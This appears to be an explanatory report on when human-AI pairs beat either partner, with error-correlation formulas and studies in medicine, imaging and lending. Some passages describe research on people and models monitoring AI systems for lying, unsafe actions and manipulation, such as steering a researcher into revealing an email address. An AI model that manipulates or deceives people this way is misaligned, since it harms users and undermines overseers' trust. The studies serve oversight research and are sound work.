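Both measures describe how the best combination uses the two partners, not whether the pair is accurate. Rastogi and colleagues investigated how the partners are used in a computer simulation, with two statistical models standing in for the person and the AI. The models had to predict the sum of ten random features plus random noise. Both saw some of the features, and each alone saw half of the rest. Each learned from 8,000 examples, and the researchers then calculated the best weights for 2,000 new cases.

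The best combination relied more on merging the partners' answers within each case when they shared few features, and more on sending each case to one partner when they shared most features. One passage in the paper has this reversed, but the plotted results and their caption both show the pattern described here.

Merging two predictions can work when the true value lies between them. Suppose that the partners share no features, that the person's five features add up to 3, and that the AI's add up to −2. The person predicts 3 and the AI predicts −2, while the true value, ignoring noise, is 1. Giving the person's prediction a weight of 0.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.4 produces exactly 1. When the partners share most of their features, their predictions are closer together, and noise is more likely to push the true value outside the range between them. When that happens, the best choice is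 whichever prediction is nearer to the true value.

The set-up implies that the true value lies between the two predictions in about 45% of cases when the partners share no features, which falls to about 33% when they share eight of the ten. So in more than half of cases, the best weighted average uses only one partner's answer, even when the partners share no information.

This is partly because a weighted average is a poor way to combine separate pieces of information. Suppose the person's features add up to 3 and the AI's to 2, so the true value is 5. Every weighted average of the two lies between 2 and 3. If the partners explained what their predictions were based on, they could add the predictions together. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the best combination may not be a weighted average and leave such cases to future work.

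The best way to combine the partners also depends on how they differ. In another simulation, one model's objective was to keep the average error low, while the other's weighted errors to imitate people's tendency to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. The best combination sent most cases to a single model, even when the pair's objective was a mixture of the two.

All of these results describe an ideal pair, because the simulation used the true answer to set the weights for each case. Real partners have to weight the answers without knowing which is closer to the truth. The simulation is useful for choosing which arrangement to try first, but not for predicting how much a real pair would gain.

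### Two experiments on information and ability

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two possible sources, differences in the information the partners have and differences in what they can do with it. They tested each in an online experiment. Participants gave their own answer to each case, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

In the experiment on information, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI had learned from a dataset of 15,474 houses, using each house's address, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw the same facts as the AI, and 48 of the 101 also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

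In the experiment on ability, 144 participants identified objects in 15 distorted images. About half worked with an ordinary image-recognition system. The others worked with one also trained on people's answers, so that it would learn to do well on images that people find hard. Each system misidentified 4 of the 15 images, but not the same 4.

The first three columns show average errors, so lower figures are better. The last two columns are relative to the AI, which did better than the people in every case.

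| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Potential | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $42,995 | $2,985 |
| House prices, photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $61,970 | $15,071 |
| Images, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 6.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Images, complementary AI | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 24.8 points | 12.1 points |

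The photographs made people more accurate, but people working alone were still much worse than the AI. Even so, the pair beat the AI by about 9%. Without photographs, the pair's small advantage over the AI could easily have been due to chance. This is good evidence that a weaker partner can improve the result by having information that the stronger one lacks.

The image results show how much overlap in errors matters. People were about equally accurate in the two groups, and so were the two AI systems, but the pair with the complementary AI made about 40% fewer errors than the other pair. Both pairs did significantly better than the AI alone.

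In both experiments, participants also used a larger share of the potential when there was more of it. The realised gain rose from 7% to 24% of the potential for house prices, and from 30% to 49% for images. Hemmer and colleagues report higher shares, rising from 34% to 45% and from 58% to 89%, because they count only improvements on cases where the person's own answer was better than the AI's. They separately count harm, such as when a participant moved away from a good AI estimate. With the complementary AI, participants gained 22.0 percentage points from those improvements and lost 9.9 from the harm.

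The gain for images is probably larger than an organisation could expect. The researchers picked 15 images on which the complementary AI and the ordinary one were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Across the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one. An organisation that trained an AI to complement its staff might therefore have to accept a less accurate AI, and would need to check that the smaller overlap in mistakes made up for it.

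### Which human advantages have lasted?

Much of the human side of the Fitts list is out of date. De Winter and Dodou reported that by 2011 some computers already surpassed people, at least under some conditions, at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions. The list included inductive reasoning because nobody in 1951 had built a machine that could do it, but machine learning consists largely of drawing general rules from examples.

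Judgement and improvisation are harder to measure, but an organisation can no longer assume that its staff are better at them. In the randomised study of American physicians described earlier, leading language models working alone outscored physicians who had help from an AI, although the physicians still had something to contribute.

The claims about reasoning in Rastogi and colleagues' taxonomy also need newer evidence. They rest largely on research from 2017 and earlier, when a typical system learned one task from a large set of labelled examples. Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, and they can write fluent explanations. The taxonomy lists both abilities as human strengths. People may still reason better than a particular model about particular cases, but only a test with that model can show whether they do.

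Such a test can go out of date quickly. In the inventory games, participants seemed to help by spotting things the language models sometimes missed. A shop that kept its planners for that reason should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

Some of the machines' supposed strengths have also changed. Rastogi and colleagues describe standard machine-learning systems as perfectly consistent, always giving the same output for the same input, and set aside systems that involve chance. Language models usually involve chance, so they can give different answers to the same question. An organisation that wants an AI for its consistency has to test its consistency too.

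Private information is different, because even a more capable model can't use facts that nobody has given it, unless it can infer them from something else. But people can lose this advantage without any progress in AI. The participants with photographs knew more than the AI only because the researchers had kept the photographs from it. Many current systems can interpret images, so an estate agent could remove most of that advantage by supplying the photographs. What a nurse notices about a patient stops being private once the nurse types it into a record that the AI reads.

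The information must also improve the prediction, and an organisation can test this statistically on past cases. A person's extra knowledge adds nothing if it is irrelevant or if the AI's data already reflects it. The AI can also have information that the person lacks. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that uses laser sensors whose readings the driver cannot see.

Authority to act depends on rules and the tools available. The child-protection worker can phone a school because the agency allows it and the school will answer. An AI system could make some of the same calls if the agency gave it a phone line and permission, but a law might reserve the final decision for a person however accurate the AI became. If the worker contributes mainly by gathering more information, an experiment that gives both partners a fixed file and asks for a yes or no won't measure that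 contribution. A fair test would let the worker make the calls and count the time they take.

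## How must the errors of the two differ for a combination to do better?

How much a person's different strengths could add to an AI depends on how often the two are wrong on the same cases. This overlap and the two error rates are enough to calculate the best result possible from choosing between their answers.

### The limit set by shared errors

A rule that picks either the person's answer or the AI's in each case can't be right when both are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − b, where b is the share of cases that both get wrong.

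If the errors were independent, b would be the person's error rate multiplied by the AI's. In practice some cases are hard for everyone, so b is usually larger. The correlation between the errors, r, measures the difference. To calculate it, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then take the ordinary correlation between the person's scores and the AI's. Rearranging the definition of a correlation gives

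b = e<sub>person</sub> × e<sub>AI</sub> + r × √(e<sub>person</sub>(1 − e<sub>person</sub>) × e<sub>AI</sub>(1 − e<sub>AI</sub>))

where e is an error rate. The complementarity potential is the smaller of the two error rates minus b.

For example, suppose a person is wrong on 25% of cases and an AI on 12%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.12 = 3% of cases. The square root of 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.88 is about 0.141, so each 0.1 increase in the correlation between their errors adds about 1.4 percentage points to the shared errors and reduces the potential gain from combining them by the same amount.

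| Error correlation | Both wrong | Ceiling | Only the person right (the potential) | Only the AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 9.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.64 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 0% | 13.0% |

The potential falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.64, when the person also makes every error that the AI makes. The correlation cannot go any higher, because someone who is wrong on 25% of cases must be wrong on at least 13% that the AI gets right. Only partners with equal error rates can reach a correlation of 1. If one partner is much more accurate than the other, a correlation that sounds moderate can therefore mean that the pairing has no potential. The earlier table of 100 cases had a correlation of 0.35 and a potential of 7 points.

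### Overlap in three recent studies

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions about checking AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or whether a planned action is unsafe. They compared the most common answer among three people with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, made a similar comparison with GPT-5 Mini, using questions on science, long texts, facts and deception. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the majority view of senior experts with that of a group of specially trained language models on 89 items. The correlations below can be calculated from the other columns.

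| | People right | AI right | Both wrong | Error correlation | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 12.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 22.2% | 0.29 | 8.9 points |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | 41.6% | 62.9% | 22.5% | 0.03 | 14.6 points |

Both partners were wrong on about 22% of cases in all three studies, but the potential differed because the AI systems left different numbers of errors for people to correct. The correlation alone would have been a poor guide, because both it and the potential were lower in Xu and colleagues' study than in Shi and colleagues'.

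These figures probably overstate how much a combination could help in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose sets of questions on which a model scored below 70%, and Xu and colleagues left out a set on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time.

A second AI may be a worse partner for an AI than a person would be. On the questions that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Picking the correct answer whenever either partner gave it would have scored 78% to 79% for a person and a model, compared with 75% for the two models.

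Neither team came close to these ceilings. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 of the available 8.9 points by using confidence to decide whose answer to accept. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, and even when they counted only the best rule for each in hindsight, the combinations scored on average 0.3 points below the better partner.

### When overruling the AI pays

On yes-or-no questions, suppose the person replaces the AI's answer in a share d of all cases, and is right in a fraction q of those. Each correct replacement removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so

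accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + d × q − d × (1 − q) = accuracy of the AI + d × (2q − 1)

The pair beats the AI only if q is more than one half, as in the broken-leg example. The person's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, so someone who is right only 60% of the time can improve on an excellent AI by overruling it rarely and for good reasons. Campagner and colleagues build their theory of synergy on a version of this condition and a matching one for the AI's corrections of the person.

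The condition is looser when there are more than two possible answers, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another. The person only has to correct more answers than they spoil. If a birdwatcher overrules an AI on ten birds, the birdwatcher might be right about four and the AI about three, with both wrong about the other three. The pair then gets one more bird right than the AI would have alone, even though six of the ten replacements were wrong.

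In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people failed this test even though they had some sense of when to trust themselves. The AI contradicted the person's first answer correctly in 21% of cases and wrongly in 13%. When contradicted, people adopted only 34% of the correct advice and kept 80% of their own correct answers, so they overruled the AI mistakenly in 0.66 × 21 ≈ 13.9% of cases and correctly in 0.80 × 13 = 10.4%. Only 43% of their overrulings were right, which made them about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI.

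People in these datasets were 1.2 times as likely to keep their answer when it was right as when it was wrong. To match the AI, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as likely (21 / 13). For any pair, the ratio needed to match the AI is the share of cases that only the AI gets right divided by the share that only the person gets right.

For the person with 25% errors and the AI with 12%, the ratio is 2.4 if their errors are independent and 7.6 if the correlation is 0.5. Error overlap therefore lowers the most that a pair could gain, and the person needs much better judgement to gain anything.

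### Trading accuracy for independence

A less accurate partner can be the better choice if its errors are more independent. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They took 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each to four different degrees, making 4,800 images. They had 145 people name the objects and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs, each trained to four different degrees on distorted images, gave a probability for every category.

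A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two programs, or one of each. Steyvers and colleagues required the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which is a stricter standard than complementarity as defined so far.

The model assumes that each partner has an internal score for every category, and that the correct category tends to score higher. Let s be the size of that advantage relative to the random noise in the scores, and ρ the correlation between the two partners' noise. This is a correlation between underlying scores, so it is not the same as r. If the two partners' noise is equally large, the strength S of the best possible combination is given by

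S² = (s<sub>person</sub>² + s<sub>AI</sub>² − 2ρ × s<sub>person</sub> × s<sub>AI</sub>) / (1 − ρ²)

If two people each have strength s, their combined strength S is given by S² = 2s² / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula applies to two equally strong programs. In both cases, the second one adds less as ρ rises.

In the data, ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Mixed pairs often met the stricter standard, but only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues mapped where this should happen using correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of programs. With these values, the formula implies that a mixed pair will meet the standard only if the program's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the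 person's and the program's noise were independent, the range would widen only to between about 0.5 and 2.4 times.

An ideal combination almost always beats each partner alone, but perhaps by very little. Suppose the person is half as strong as the AI. If their noise is independent, the combination is 12% stronger than the AI alone. If their noise has a correlation of 0.4, the combination is only 0.6% stronger, and a few poor decisions would wipe out that advantage.

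On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers and 72.2% when it also used both partners' confidence ratings. Correcting for typical mistakes with particular categories raised accuracy to 74.8%. The programs are old, but the mathematics does not depend on them, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to language models.

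### Why fixed weights can fail

A weighted average can use the same weights in every case or vary them. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) investigate when weighting can achieve complementarity. They divide cases into types, so that each partner has one level of error for each type, and assume that the pair's error on any type lies between the person's and the AI's.

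Under these assumptions, a pair that uses fixed weights can't do better than both the person and the AI. If the person's average error is H, the AI's is A, and the person always has weight w, the pair's average error is wH + (1 − w)A, which is between H and A. Varying the weights by type of case can't make the pair better than both either if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, because the pair could do no better than to follow that partner throughout.

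To succeed, the pair has to rely more on the person for the types of case where the person is relatively strong. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, a doctor and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The patients are split evenly between two types, and the figures are average errors in grades.

| | Doctor | AI | Weight on the doctor | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
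| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A weight of 0.5 for both types would give an average error of 0.625, which is worse than the AI alone. Even sensible weights don't help if the partners' strengths are too similar. If the doctor's errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the AI's were 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be the same as before, but the weights in the table would give the pair an error of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the AI alone.

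The general condition, when the AI is better on average, is that the pair beats it if

covariance of (weight on the person) and (AI's error − person's error) > (H − A) × average weight on the person

The left side measures how well the weights follow the person's relative strengths. The right side is the loss from relying on a partner who is worse on average. In the table, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.125. The difference of 0.05 equals the pair's improvement over the AI. In the version with more similar strengths, the left side falls to 0.10.

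A pair can do better even when both partners find the same type of case harder. In another example, the doctor's error is 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, while the AI's is 0.53 and 0.47. The same weights again give the pair an average error of 0.45, because the doctor is much better than the AI on type 2.

Xu and colleagues found that people and an AI missed different kinds of manipulative AI behaviour, which a designer might use when pairing them. People caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a researcher into revealing an email address, that the AI missed, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people missed. The test had only 100 items, so the pattern needs checking on more cases.

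A pair can lower the average error and still leave some patients worse off. In the table, the average error for type 2 patients was 0.35 with the doctor alone and 0.46 with the pair. Under Donahue and colleagues' assumptions, a pair that achieves complementarity can never reduce the doctor's error on every type of case. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and always following the AI would then be best.

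These results do not apply to numerical estimates whose errors can cancel out. When the true value lies between the two estimates, combining them can give a smaller error than either partner's, which the model rules out. If neither partner has a consistent bias, some fixed weighted average of their estimates will have a lower average squared error than the better partner's when the correlation between their signed errors (positive for overestimates, negative for underestimates) is less than the better partner's typical error divided by the weaker partner's. With typical errors of $15,000 and $20,000, for example, the correlation must be below 0.75.

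### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A pair that settles disagreements by following the more confident partner can be less accurate than either partner alone, even if both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, it is less accurate than the worse partner in some situations.

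The method they use in their proof yields a small example. Suppose a loan officer and an AI each estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and the lender follows whichever estimate is further from 50%. The first nine borrowers are as follows:

| Borrowers | Outcome | Officer's estimate | AI's estimate | Lender's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Default | 2/3 | 1/4 | No default (wrong) |
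| 1 | No default | 2/3 | 0 | No default (right) |
| 6 | No default | 0 | 1/4 | No default (right) |

Both partners are calibrated. The officer gives three borrowers a two-thirds chance of defaulting, and two of them default. The AI gives eight borrowers a one-quarter chance, and two of them default. If each predicts whichever outcome they consider more likely, the officer is right on 8 of the 9 borrowers and the AI on 7. The lender's rule is also right on 7.

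If we add nine more borrowers with the officer's and the AI's estimates swapped, each partner is right on 15 of the 18, but the lender is right on only 14. The officer and the AI are never wrong about the same borrower, so a lender who always chose the right partner would have been right on all 18.

The rule fails because each partner's estimates are calibrated on average, but may not be in the cases where the other partner disagrees. Of the borrowers to whom the AI gives a one-quarter chance of default, a quarter do default, including all of those to whom the officer gives a two-thirds chance.

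The one exception is when a calibrated partner is completely certain, because that partner is then always right, whatever the other thinks. A pair can therefore safely let one partner make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious errors. Peng and colleagues give the example of sports officials who defer to a machine when it is certain, as with line calls in tennis. Meehl's broken leg is a similar case, except that the person overrules the machine. Being 95% confident is not enough for a guarantee, since the person could be wrong much more than 5% of the time in the cases where they overrule the AI.

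The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee without knowing how the partners' estimates relate to each other. It does not show that such rules usually fail, and confidence clearly helped in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. A lender with records of both partners' past estimates could find that borrowers always defaulted when one partner's estimate was two thirds and the other's was one quarter. A rule based on this pattern would get all 18 borrowers right.

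Such records may still not be enough. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to past results, but the confidence signals were weak. If Sonnet had answered one question correctly and another wrongly, comparing its stated confidence on the two would identify the correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for agreement among the three people was only 64%.

### When wrong answers scatter

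The study of medical diagnoses that the Max Planck Society summarised, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), shows what a combination can gain from different errors under favourable conditions. It used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 responses, each listing one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in the same cases.

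The physicians and models never saw each other's answers. A program matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis one point every time it was ranked first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate each source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the most points came first in the combined list.

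One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although most models were better than the average physician. Groups that mixed several physicians with models did best. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average physician, generally improved results slightly.

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. For the model with the fewest misses, these figures imply that both it and the physician missed the diagnosis in about 24% of all cases. The potential gain was therefore about 10 points, with an error correlation of about 0.3. Groups of five physicians named the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed.

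These correlations are no lower than in some of the studies where combining answers gained almost nothing. The result may be better partly because the questions were open-ended, so two partners who were both wrong could give different answers. The medical terminology has more than 83,000 disorders, and a physician and a model that were both wrong seldom put the same disease first. Correct diagnoses received points from several sources, while the points for wrong diagnoses were spread across different diseases. Two models were more likely than a physician and a model to share a wrong diagnosis.

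Ranked lists also let a group reach an answer that nobody put first. If first place earns 1 point and second place earns half a point, three equally weighted diagnosticians who each put a different disease first but the same disease second will choose the shared one, by 1.5 points to 1. The limit on choosing between two first answers does not apply to such a group.

The benefit in a clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they report as an upper bound. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians added least to the strongest of them, so a newer model could leave physicians fewer errors to correct.

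### A proposed correlation threshold

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a threshold for rules that combine two partners' answers using confidence. If the partners' errors are correlated above that threshold, the pair can't do better than both partners working alone. By their account, when each partner is right 80% of the time, the error correlation must be below 0.8.

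Their formula does not support this. For two partners with the same accuracy a, it reduces to a² / (1 − a). At 80% accuracy, that is 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula would not rule out any correlation. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near chance, where its value is close to a. Guo and colleagues also write that nearly perfect partners need a correlation near zero, but a threshold equal to a would rise towards 1 as the partners improved.

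No threshold based only on accuracy and error correlation can be right in general, because the gain also depends on whether the partners can tell which of them is right. Two equally accurate partners with any error correlation below 1 are each right on some cases that the other gets wrong. If their confidence always shows who is right, they can gain by settling every disagreement correctly. They gain nothing, even when their errors are independent, if neither their confidence nor any other clue helps them tell who is right.

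Guo and colleagues also argue that the threshold falls in proportion to 1 / √(K − 1) as the number of possible answers, K, grows. With 83,000 possible disorders, it would be close to zero. Yet the physicians and models did better together, even though the correlation was about 0.3.

In the image data that Steyvers and colleagues collected, Guo and colleagues found that pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained almost nothing. This is evidence that less correlated errors tend to help, but not that the boundary is sharp.

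### Overlap can grow when people see the AI's answers

Independent answers show how much potential a pairing starts with, but some of it may disappear once the person sees the AI's answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Among people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, the figure was 20.6%. The potential therefore dropped from 12.7 points to about 7.

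This change would not have been visible in the overall figures. People who saw Sonnet's suggestions did better on the questions it got right, so their total accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The researchers caution that this comparison does not establish that the suggestions caused the difference.

People can also misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the key quantity is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The model assumes that people treat the AI's recommendation as separate evidence even when it is based on facts they have already used, so they count those facts twice.

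For example, suppose that 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and that a positive test is four times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. After a positive test, the chance that a patient has the disease rises from 20% to 50%. If an AI then recommends treatment because of the same test, the doctor has learned nothing new. A doctor who treats the recommendation as a second positive test will put the chance at 80% instead of 50%.

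In the model, advice always helps when the person and the AI share little of their information. With more sharing, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more capable one can produce complementarity. Beyond a certain level of sharing, complementarity is impossible however good the AI is. A designer could reduce the double counting of shared information by showing which facts the AI used, provided the person then accounts for the overlap.

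## How can one test whether people know something the model does not?

Organisations often have records of past cases that include the facts a model would receive, the judgement of whoever handled each case, and the outcome. An analyst can use these records to test whether staff know something useful that the model doesn't, before anyone builds a system that pairs them.

One can test this by checking whether people can distinguish between cases where the model has the same inputs. If two patients have identical records and a doctor can tell which of them will get worse, the doctor must be using information that isn't in the records. Comparing the accuracy of the staff and the model doesn't answer the question, because someone who usually predicts less well than a formula may still know a relevant fact that the formula doesn't include.

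Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, a claim that they keep unless the data count strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same inputs, the person's judgement gives no further clue to the outcome. If X stands for the model's inputs, H for the human judgement and Y for the outcome, this means

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

The left side is the chance of an outcome given both the inputs and the judgement, and the right side is the chance given the inputs alone.

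### Swapping judgements between similar cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues proposed a test of this hypothesis in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The analyst doesn't need a finished model, only the inputs that a model would use. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up past cases whose inputs are identical or very similar.
2. Count the errors in the human judgements as they stand.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the pair's two judgements if it lands heads, and count the errors again. Repeat this many times.
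4. Work out how often the swapped judgements have as few errors as the real ones, or fewer.

If a person knows nothing relevant that the model doesn't, swapping their judgements between two cases that look identical to the model should make no systematic difference to the number of errors. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the person probably knew something that distinguished the cases.

For example, suppose a doctor has decided whether to admit each of 80 patients, who form 40 pairs with identical records within each pair. In 10 pairs, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two needed hospital care. The doctor admitted the patient who needed care in 9 of these pairs. In the other 30 pairs, the doctor admitted both patients, and 40 of these 60 did not need hospital care.

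| Pairs | Real errors | Errors if every pair is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 9 where the doctor admitted the right patient | 0 | 18 |
| 1 where the doctor admitted the wrong patient | 2 | 0 |
| 30 where the doctor admitted both | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 58 |

Random swaps produce 50 errors on average. Coin flips would produce 42 or fewer only if they left the right patient admitted in at least 9 of the first 10 pairs. The probability of that is 11/1,024, or about 1%, so the doctor's choices are unlikely to be luck.

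The doctor passes the test despite being wrong about more than half of the patients. An algorithm has to give the same answer for two patients with identical records, so it makes one error in each of the first 10 pairs. If it is right about 50 of the other 60 patients, it makes only 20 errors, compared with the doctor's 42. It still lacks something that the doctor knows.

Only pairs in which both the judgements and the outcomes differ can affect the result. With just four such pairs, a doctor would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right by luck, so most researchers would not accept a perfect score as evidence. A negative result can therefore mean that there were too few records. It also applies only to the people, inputs and outcome tested. Doctors who examine patients might pass the test even if doctors who only read the patients' files fail it.

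### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

*Auditing for Human Expertise* applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and signs of liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The test indicated that the doctors were using information that the score did not capture.

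Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) report in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that these patients numbered 3,617 and came from three hospitals. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Share of patients with bad outcomes who were admitted |
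|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors' share of correct decisions was low partly because they were cautious, since sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously is much worse than admitting someone who isn't. A hospital that looked only at that share might have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add.

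The score rounds some measurements. For example, it places a patient's haemoglobin level in a band, while the doctor can see the exact figure. Some of what the doctors knew may therefore have already been in the hospital's computers, and a model with access to the full record could have used it. A positive result shows that people know more than a particular set of inputs contains, not that no machine could replace them.

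### When no two cases match

Identical cases are rare even with simple data. Grouping 2,893 of the patients by the nine facts behind the bleeding score produced 669 groups, most with only a few people. No two X-ray images are likely to be identical, so an analyst has to pair similar ones instead.

Loose matching can make people seem to know more than they do. Suppose an analyst pairs a patient with a blood pressure of 95 with one at 105. A doctor who admits only the first may be reacting to the lower figure, which the model also has. Stricter matching reduces this problem but leaves fewer pairs, which makes it harder to detect knowledge the model lacks.

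One way to check the matching is to run the same test on the predictions of a model that uses only the recorded inputs. These predictions can't reflect private information, so if swapping them within pairs makes them significantly worse, the paired cases differ too much in their recorded inputs.

### Groups that look alike to the models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid the need for near-identical cases. They look for groups of cases in which no available model can predict who will have which outcome, then check whether human judgements can. The simplest way to form such groups is to put together all the cases that one model scores the same.

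They define the groups using covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when there is no such tendency. A group S looks alike to a set of models if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number that the analyst chooses. The analyst then calculates the covariance between the human judgements and the outcomes in the same group. For yes-or-no predictions, Alur and colleagues prove that if the models could account for everything the judgements reveal, this second covariance would be at most √(α/2). A larger figure shows that the people are adding something.

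Suppose a set of models gives the same prediction for 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. The predictions have zero covariance with the outcome, and the models' best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for every patient. A doctor says that 50 of the patients are ill and is right about 35 of them, so the doctor's judgments have a covariance with the outcome of 0.35 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10. If a hospital assigned a 70% chance of illness to the patients the doctor calls ill and 30% to the others, the average squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

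In general, using the human judgements within a group lowers the squared error, compared with any model in the set, by at least

4 × (human covariance)² − 2α

The formula has a factor of 4 because the exact reduction is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the judgements, and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter. In the example α is zero, so the formula gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, the same as the improvement calculated directly.

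### What radiologists added to eight models

Alur and colleagues tried this method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the models. But in one group of 148 patients (29.6% of the total), all eight models gave every patient a positive answer, while the radiologists could partly tell these patients apart.

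The rates that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not:

| | Collapsed lungs detected (of 106) | Other patients cleared (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists did better than every model in this group on the measure that Alur and colleagues use, a form of correlation. Yet a hospital that replaced the models' answers with a radiologist's would have gained one correct answer or lost nine. When radiologist 1 said that a lung had not collapsed, it had collapsed in 17 of 35 cases. That answer is still informative, because it lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%, but it is a poor reason to send someone home. The 29.6% is therefore the share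 of patients about whom radiologists had information to add, which is far larger than the share whose diagnoses they would have corrected.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information. They noticed something in the images that those eight models missed, and a better model might detect it. Alur and colleagues found similar results for two other conditions, but had too little data to be sure about two more.

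Another of their experiments used a much larger set of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The models were small decision trees, which make predictions through a short series of questions about the data. They used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and the spread of their ages. The predictor the researchers built from these trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of people. But among photographs it scored similarly, people's guesses still helped predict which groups had escaped.

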